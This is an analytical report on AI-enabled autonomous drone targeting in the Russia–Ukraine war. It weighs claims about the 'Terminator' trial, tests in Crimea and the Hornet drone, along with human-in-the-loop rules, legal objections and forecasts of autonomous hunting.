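The confirmation rule slows interceptors. If one person needed five seconds to confirm each target, approving 64 attacks in a row would take more than five minutes, during which a Shahed flying at 180 km/h would travel 16 km. When asked, Kokhanovskyy said he would very much like to use such systems with full autonomy. Dropping the confirmation for interceptors would be a much smaller step than allowing "Terminator" mode, because a Shahed has nobody on board.

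Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that the rule of keeping a human in the loop protects anyone. He told UNITED24 Media that it is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described in Gaza support his view. But an FPV pilot watching a target through a camera has more information than an officer reading a name on a list, so the rule may be more effective for drone strikes than for approving targets in an intelligence office.

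### The tests in Crimea

At the end of July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea, Meduza reports. He had been defense minister for six months until President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed him in the middle of that month. According to Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, Fedorov said the drones had hit fuel depots and military equipment in a series of attacks without killing any civilians.

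The published summaries of his remarks don't give the size of the search areas, the number or type of drones, or how often they missed. Crimea covers about 27,000 square km, so naming the peninsula barely narrows the location.

Fedorov is a better source for these tests than Kokhanovskyy is for his trial, because he was the minister whose department would have known about them. But he had also promoted such weapons publicly, so he had a reason to play down any harm the tests did. His claim about civilians is the hardest to accept on trust, because satellite pictures can show a burned fuel tank but not whether a night watchman was standing next to it. Meduza reported more cautiously that no deaths from the attacks had been reported. Russia controls access to Crimea, so deaths there could easily go unreported.

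The two kinds of target also imply different amounts of freedom for the software. A fuel depot doesn't move, so planners could have chosen it beforehand and left the drone to pick a fuel tank, much as Russian operators apparently did with the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Trucks and air defense vehicles do move, so a drone without an operator has to search for them, and it may find one in a parking lot or on a village street.

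Drones in Crimea pose less risk to Ukrainian soldiers than those in the earlier trial near Chasiv Yar, but more risk to civilians. Ukrainian soldiers were close by in the earlier trial and most civilians had left, whereas Crimea has about two million residents and hardly any Ukrainian soldiers. An army's most selfish reason to tightly restrict such drones is the danger to its own troops, and that danger is nearly absent in Crimea.

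The tests also seem to conflict with a ministry rule that a person must approve each strike. Tests may be exempt, or the ministry may count choosing the area as approval. Fedorov's reported remarks don't make clear which is the case.

### Fedorov's argument

Fedorov bases his case on a shortage of soldiers. His aide Valeriya Ionan told The New York Times that he "believes in the mathematics of war" and expects robots eventually to fight each other in a kill zone empty of people, according to razomua.media. In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, he describes a first stage in which remote control moves soldiers farther from danger and a second in which autonomous systems attack targets independently.

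He also argues that Ukraine has to stay ahead of Russian defenses. Ukraine was relying heavily on mid-range drones to strike Russian supply lines, and NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026) lists Crimea among the places where Fedorov wanted these strikes. In June he said that Russia had no answer to them yet but would find one, and that Ukraine would then need something new. According to dev.ua, he said the next step was cheap drones that "will search for targets and destroy them". McAuliffe fears that this pressure will push people out of targeting, though here a minister was acting before the enemy had a countermeasure.

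His boldest claim is that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and will protect the countries that have them. The comparison is weak. Nuclear weapons deter because using even a few would be catastrophic, whereas both armies in Ukraine use drones every day and neither has stopped attacking. Russia is also testing drones that pick their own targets, so Ukraine would have no monopoly.

The argument about sparing soldiers is stronger, since a drone that needs no pilot attacks without tying up a trained person. But it applies more to the front than to Crimea, where Ukrainian pilots flying mid-range strikes were already far from danger. Letting the drones there choose targets does more to save pilots' time and defeat jamming than to save their lives.

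### Objections from the army and from lawyers

Critics inside the Ukrainian army considered Fedorov's ideas about robot warfare fanciful, because drones work badly in fog and wind and soldiers in the trenches still need other weapons, according to MTV Uutiset's *Myllerrys Ukrainan johdossa kiihtyy*, a Finnish news report. Fedorov had criticized purchases of artillery shells that the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, wanted, and Zelenskyy sided with Syrskyi. A lawmaker from the president's party told NPR that Fedorov lost his job over his conscription reforms and clashes with the generals.

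His dismissal is therefore poor evidence that Ukraine rejected autonomous targeting. Zelenskyy chose Yevhenii Khmara, head of the Security Service, as acting minister and praised his experience in operations that rely on technology. The Security Service had carried out Operation Spiderweb. In late August, Meduza still described the Crimea tests as under way.

The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law of war governs human decisions and doesn't account for what these machines do. He also argues that many of them are black boxes whose responses to their surroundings are hard to foresee. He wants rules that cover more than the intent of individual people. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there is "a need, clearly, for clarity".

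In the "Terminator" trial, someone chose the area, set the target classes and launched ten drones knowing that nobody could stop them, and that person can be held responsible for the choice. The launch crew could not know who would be in the area when the drones arrived. A prosecutor could show that the crew accepted a risk, but would find it much harder to show that anyone meant to kill a particular medic or prisoner.

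Supporters could reply that an artillery barrage on the same field would also kill whoever was there. As with target lock, the comparison is limited because a drone can follow a person who runs. If the drone has no video link, there is also no operator to see a soldier trying to surrender to it.

### A set area with an open choice inside it

| Dimension | "Terminator" trial | Crimea tests |
|---|---|---|
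| Search area | One chosen area near the front, size unpublished | Somewhere in Crimea, size unpublished |
| Time allowed | Unknown, with battery life as the outer limit | Unknown |
| Target class | "Everything it sees", by Kokhanovskyy's account | Unknown; the reported hits were on fuel depots and military equipment |
| Who picks the object and the aim point | People picked the area, and the software picked the object | The software, though people may have picked the depots |
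| Switching targets | Unknown | Unknown |
| Number of attacks | Probably one per drone, with ten drones | Unknown, over a series of attacks |
| Recall | None after launch | Unknown |

The search area in the trial was probably small, because small quadcopters can't search much ground. If each drone arrived with ten minutes of battery left, flew at 40 km/h and its camera covered a strip 100 metres wide, it could search about 0.7 square km. Ten drones on separate paths could cover just under 7 square km, or a square about 2.6 km a side.

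The trial was limited to that square and to the life of the drones' batteries, but there was almost no limit on the kind of target they could attack. A mission-bounded weapon needs all three limits, so the drones did not qualify, although they were not free to roam anywhere. The safety of anyone else depended on the planners being right that only Russian soldiers were in the square, and on the drones staying inside it.

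The Crimea tests may have had a narrower list of targets than the trial but a wider area to search. If so, the two cases don't form a trend in which every limit loosens. If the drones went only to depots that planners had picked, the tests were narrower than the trial in both targets and area. If they searched the roads for army trucks, Ukraine had moved from one field at the front to a region full of civilian traffic.

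## Drones over supply roads and the forecasts of autonomous hunting

While Ukraine reportedly tested drones that choose their own targets in Crimea, American-built Hornet drones were attacking the roads that supply the peninsula. According to one report, Hornets hunt trucks "autonomously", but a former Ukrainian drone pilot says a person chooses the target and software finishes the attack. The difference affects forecasts, because anyone who believes that Hornets already hunt alone will expect full autonomy much sooner.

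### The kill zone

The kill zone along the front has grown with the range of small drones. Within months in 2025, the reach of Russian fiber-optic drones increased from about 7 km to about 20 km. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, puts the limit of FPV drones at around 35 km behind the front.

Axe says the front is 700 miles (about 1,100 km) long. Along one side, a strip 7 km deep covers 7,700 square km, and one 35 km deep covers 38,500. The comparison is rough because the two depths apply to different drones, and a truck 30 km back is presumably in less danger than one 3 km back.

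Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, attributes 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides to drones. He writes that the widening zone has pushed both armies to move in small groups, which makes a breakthrough almost impossible. He thinks this may help explain why Ukraine looks for success farther back, by attacking Russian supplies and energy sites.

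Few civilians remain in much of the kill zone, largely because anyone living there has to use roads that drones watch. UN investigators found that Russian drone attacks in the Kherson region had helped drive civilians out, and classed this as forcible transfer.

Letting machines search for targets is more tempting in areas with few civilians. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that attacks on targets chosen by machines become easier to justify the more a commander can assume that anyone moving in the area is hostile. Recognition software also raises far fewer false alarms where there are few civilian vehicles.

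But the assumption that everyone in an area is hostile can be badly wrong. People still live in Kherson, within easy reach of Russian drones, and the posts declaring that "any movement is a target" there applied it to a city. Soldiers are also becoming harder to recognize. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that troops wear civilian clothes to escape drones, and that autonomous targeting has trouble telling fighters from civilians. Two people in ordinary coats on a farm track could be infantry or a couple fetching water. A commander who assumes that everyone there is hostile has decided they are targets before the drone takes off.

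### The Hornet and the roads behind the front

Ukrainian soldiers call attacks between about 35 and 300 km behind the front "middle strike". The best-known drone for these attacks is the Hornet, made by Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, although some reports name Swift Beat as the maker. According to Lrytas' *Ukrainiečiai ėmėsi netikėtų sprendimų* (2026), a Lithuanian report, the Hornet has a wingspan of about 2 metres, carries about 5 kg and flies at roughly 100 km/h. Farrell puts the price at around $5,000 and says that Hornets hit fuel transporters and supply trucks in large numbers.

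Tochnyi, an analysis group cited by Lrytas, counted at least 288 Ukrainian mid-range strikes in March 2026, more than twice the February figure. The count covers every type of drone, and the targets included depots, power infrastructure and air defenses as well as trucks.

Pilots from Ukraine's Azov Corps said they patrolled roads up to 160 km beyond the front. Lrytas puts the Hornet's ordinary range at about 150 km, so a drone that flew that far would have no range left to patrol. Either some Hornets have a longer range or one of the figures is imprecise. In a test that Ukrainian military channels described, a balloon carried a Hornet 42 km before releasing it at a height of about 8 km. Operators claimed this could double the range to about 300 km, but nobody has independently verified this.

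A Hornet patrolling a road 60 km behind the front would have at most 90 km of flight left for searching. With a camera strip 500 metres wide, it could cover 45 square km, nearly twice the area in the half-hour example. That is a wide mission whether a person or software does the searching.

### Which part of the flight is autonomous

The description of autonomous hunting comes from *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (Axe, 2026). Axe writes that the Azov Corps launches so many Hornets that they sometimes cross paths as they "autonomously hunt for Russian supply trucks" up to 100 miles from the front. The pilots mentioned the same distance (160 km), so the two accounts may have a common origin.

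Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyzes combat experience for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, described the Hornet more narrowly in comments to Business Insider, which UNIAN relayed. The drone connects to its operator through an onboard Starlink terminal and has target lock in case the connection breaks. He said all the systems now on the battlefield still have a human in the loop "to a significant extent".

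| Part of the flight | Who most likely does the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to the road | Software can hold the course | Accounts from both sides |
| Searching along the road | A person watching the video, perhaps with software marking vehicles | Zhluktenko and the Azov pilots, against Axe's phrase and Russian claims |
| Choosing the vehicle | A person | Zhluktenko, with no figures on exceptions |
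| The final dive | Software, at least when the link breaks | Nearly every account |

The word "autonomously" describes the flight to the road reasonably well. Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, says the Hornet navigates by optical odometry, which uses the shift of the ground between camera images to work out how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up, but image matching can correct them. Zhluktenko says some Ukrainian systems use image matching to follow a route without a person, though he doesn't name the Hornet as one of them.

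Axe's own explanations of the AI describe something narrower than autonomous hunting. In the same article he writes that the AI was meant to take over from the operator if a drone lost its signal, and in July he called it terminal guidance. The Azov pilots also described flying patrols themselves. None of this rules out a Hornet searching alone, but only one phrase suggests it, and several more detailed descriptions suggest otherwise.

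A crew could use the Hornet's Starlink terminal to watch the road and choose a truck, or to watch software choose one, so the terminal is weaker evidence that a person chose the target than it first appears. It is useful mainly for distinguishing the Hornet from the later V2U drones, whose crews had no link at all.

Zhluktenko says that steep dives and sharp maneuvers sometimes break the Starlink connection because the antenna loses contact with the satellite. The pilot can therefore lose the link during the final dive even if nobody is jamming it. At a diving speed of 200 to 300 km/h, a Hornet would cover the last kilometre in 12 to 18 seconds, so the pilot may be unable to abort for only a short time.

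The line between choosing a target and diving at it is still blurred. Lrytas reports that the Hornet can classify and attack vehicles by itself in the last phase of flight. This matters little for one truck on an empty road, but in a convoy the software might select a vehicle the pilot didn't pick, as with the system the pilot Mex described. An expert quoted by UNN thinks AI helps with target selection and recognition in nearly every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukraine publicizes, and he links this to moments when an operator can't react in time.

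The best evidence suggests that people use the Hornet to hunt for targets, while software flies the drone and completes the attack. The crews may hunt a broad range of targets. The photograph with Axe's July article shows a Hornet about to strike a van, which could be driven by soldiers or civilians. Whether the van was a proper target depended on what the crew knew about it.

### Russian accounts of the Hornet

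Russian commentators have an interest in presenting the Hornet as killing at random, but they disagree about how capable it is. According to Gazeta.ru, Kuzyakin wrote in June 2026 that it could pick targets and decide to strike without an operator, and that this broke American law. He was wrong about US policy, which doesn't forbid autonomous weapons.

By October he was describing more modest technology. He said in Lenta.ru's *Задачи Starlink в американской «машине-убийце» объяснили* (2026) that Ukraine uses the Starlink terminals to "peek" at the drones' work. Five days later, in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he called the drone's "smart AI" a myth and said it ran preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. The three statements don't contradict each other outright, because a simple program can also select a target. But the terminal he describes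 is the same hardware that Zhluktenko says connects the drone to its operator.

In June, Yuri Knutov, a Russian military historian, gave the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru the most detailed account of autonomous search. He said that a balloon carries the Hornet to an assigned map square, where the drone searches for a tank, a truck or a uniformed soldier without an operator. He guessed that it also attacks cars and buses when its battery runs low. Ukrainian sources confirm the balloon test but not the search. If Knutov were right, the mission would resemble the "Terminator" trial. Recognition code and mission settings from a captured Hornet would be much better evidence than these statements.

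### "Found it, hit it"

In October 2026, Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, reported on newer practice in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"). The report opens by quoting a speaker who says that you may not even see the target, but AI "sees it from a kilometre away" and guides with a little square.

The quotation supports a weaker claim than the title makes. Recognition software usually marks objects with a square, and the "you" who may not see the target sounds like a pilot looking at a screen. The software has taken over finding the object and perhaps steering toward it, but the quotation doesn't establish that the drone attacks without anyone's approval.

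Even so, it describes a real change from basic target lock, in which the pilot finds the vehicle first. If the software finds the vehicle from 1 km away and the picture is too poor for the pilot to make it out, the pilot can only trust the software or wait. Waiting until the drone is 300 metres from the vehicle takes about 25 seconds at 100 km/h and leaves 11 seconds to decide. A pilot who approves immediately is still in the loop but contributes little more than the officers in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on a name.

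Ukrainian institutions described a stricter arrangement at about the same time. According to OBOZ.UA, the Defense Ministry said in August that its forces used more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision, and that a person made the final decision to choose and strike a target. In October a Ukrainian association of weapons makers told RBC-Ukraine that in most combat systems the algorithm handles detection and a commander or operator decides whether to fire. The association's claim allows for exceptions, and a ministry's rule is weak evidence of what every crew does.

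### What pushes armies toward wider search

Jamming is the oldest reason for automation. Target lock already covers the final approach, however, so jamming is a reason for machine search only if the link is likely to fail before anyone has found a target. Starlink has so far made link failure a less pressing problem for Ukraine's mid-range crews. A soldier who launches the Zozulia, a larger drone that operators fly by satellite internet, told Farrell that the new drones "don't lose signal".

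The farther a drone flies, the more it depends on a satellite service that someone else controls. SpaceX cut off Russian users of Starlink in Ukraine in February 2026. A Ukrainian commander who feared the same cutoff would have reason to want drones that can search without Starlink, even if Russia never learned to jam it.

Officials and companies most often cite the shortage of pilots as the reason for autonomy, but this reason is stronger at the front than over the supply roads. Axe writes that Ukraine builds tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year. If it launched 36,000 a year, or about 100 a day, and each flight took a pilot an hour and a half, the flights would require 150 pilot hours a day, or 19 eight-hour shifts. Launching 200,000 FPV drones a month would require about 15 times as many hours, even if each flight lasted only 20 minutes. Crews also prepare, wait and rest, so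 the real numbers are higher, but a few dozen extra pilots would help the middle-strike campaign more than the FPV units.

Companies also want autonomy where the link works well. Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, automated its Blaze interceptor so that a small army could operate more drones. Blaze finds and follows its target automatically, but a person confirms the attack. If Blaze loses its link, it destroys itself rather than continuing without a person, so a lost link doesn't have to lead to more autonomy.

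### What holds them back

The risk of hitting friendly troops is the strongest restraint on autonomous hunting close to the front, where small groups from both armies move through the same ruins. Deeper in the enemy's rear there are no friendly troops to hit, but a drone could still hit farms, commuters or buses.

The two restraints are strong in different places, so there may be a band between them where both are weak. It would start far enough behind the enemy's trenches to be clear of friendly patrols and end before ordinary traffic begins. Much of the outer kill zone fits this description. If armies do routinely let drones search alone, they are more likely to start there than at the trenches or on the highways to Crimea. No army has published such a plan, and even one inhabited village in the band would undermine this reasoning.

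In military terms, a $5,000 drone that hits a wreck is a small loss, so wasted attacks alone won't stop anyone from letting drones hunt autonomously. Lack of trust is a bigger obstacle. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee who had studied AI in the war said in 2025 that every branch of Ukraine's military had told researchers it didn't yet trust the technology. A drone could already use one chip for recognition and another for flying, and make its own decision, but the military didn't allow this because there were too many errors and false positives.

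International rules add little restraint. American and Russian diplomats got a provision on human control removed from a UN draft in late September 2026, according to a Washington Post report cited by RBC-Ukraine.

### Forecasts since 2025

The same GZERO Media interviewee said that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". About eight months later, Ukraine began recovering V2U drones without modems, so the statement no longer held as a forecast for both armies. It has described ordinary Ukrainian practice much better, since most strikes in 2026 still had a pilot.

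In March 2026 the retired American general David Petraeus and the analyst Isaac Flanagan predicted that autonomous systems would "soon" work in groups the size of platoons or even battalions, sharing information and coordinating without direct human intervention. Adevărul's *Un nou tip de război se derulează în Ucraina*, a Romanian summary of their essay, adds that the technology was still at an early stage. The closest reported case is the V2U drone, which has been reported flying in groups of seven or eight, far smaller than a battalion. It isn't clear that these drones share any information about targets.

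In June 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov forecast that drones would soon search for targets themselves. Of the forecasts, his came true fastest, at least by his own account of the Crimea tests less than two months later. He was defense minister when he made the forecast, so he was partly announcing his own program.

In comments that UNIAN relayed by early August 2026, Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics said he expected "not fully autonomous, but practically autonomous operations" by robots in combat within 12 months, or by around August 2027. "Practically autonomous" is loose enough that it could describe existing systems. In June, the Defense Ministry had already described an interceptor system that automated 95 percent of an attack, with a person choosing the target and giving the order.

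In the autumn of 2026, President Zelenskyy warned of a real chance that AI, as well as people, would be making decisions on the battlefield the following year, and used this as an argument for reaching peace first. Russia had probably reached that point before he spoke, if picking one tank at a gas station counts as a decision. He may have meant decisions about where and whether to attack, but nothing documented in Ukraine comes close to AI making those.

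In September 2026 McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, wrote that a battlefield with "hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones operating" was plausible within a few years. She based this on the pace of development and production, and said it had not happened yet.

Her forecast could already be true if it means hundreds of drones over a month, but hundreds at once would require a much larger campaign. In May 2025 Russia may have been launching up to 50 V2Us a day. If it now launched the version without a modem at that rate, and those drones did choose their own targets, it would already be using more than a thousand a month. But a drone that flies 80 km at 100 km/h is in the air for only 48 minutes, so 50 launches a day would keep fewer than two in the air on average. Keeping 100 in the air around the clock would take 3,000 launches a day.

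By contrast, the expert in UNN's September article expected that operators would not disappear in the short or even the medium term. He and McAuliffe could both be right, because an army can use hundreds of autonomous drones while operators fly hundreds of thousands more.

| Forecast | Due | What it mostly depends on | What could hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GZERO Media's interviewee: full autonomy far from deployment | No date | Errors staying too costly | Already overtaken in part by Russia |
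| Petraeus and Flanagan: coordinated autonomous groups | "Soon" | Jamming, and the need to decide faster than people can | Friendly fire, and links between the drones |
| Rozhkov: practically autonomous operations | About August 2027 | Too few operators for the growing number of robots | Little, given the loose wording |
| Zelenskyy: AI making battlefield decisions | 2027 | The arms race continuing without a peace | Peace, or rules that both armies follow |
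| McAuliffe: hundreds to thousands of autonomous drones | A few years | Jamming and mass production | Friendly fire near the front and civilian traffic behind it |
| UNN's expert: operators stay | Short to medium term | The danger from errors on long flights | Armies deciding to tolerate the errors |

Forecasts that depend on jamming would weaken if drones' links improved, as they did for Ukraine's mid-range crews with Starlink. Rozhkov's forecast would still hold, because even a perfect link wouldn't increase the number of operators. The optimistic forecasts about human control assume that armies will keep caring about mistakes, and Russia's launches at Zaporizhzhia suggest that its army cares less about them than Ukraine's does.

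The Defense Ministry wants every drone at the front to have machine vision and AI. Meeting that goal would be weak evidence of autonomous hunting, because basic target lock would be enough. Hornet wreckage without a Starlink terminal or any other communications link would be better evidence. Such a drone could still have been flying to a fixed point, but one that patrolled a road without a link would have to choose its trucks by itself.
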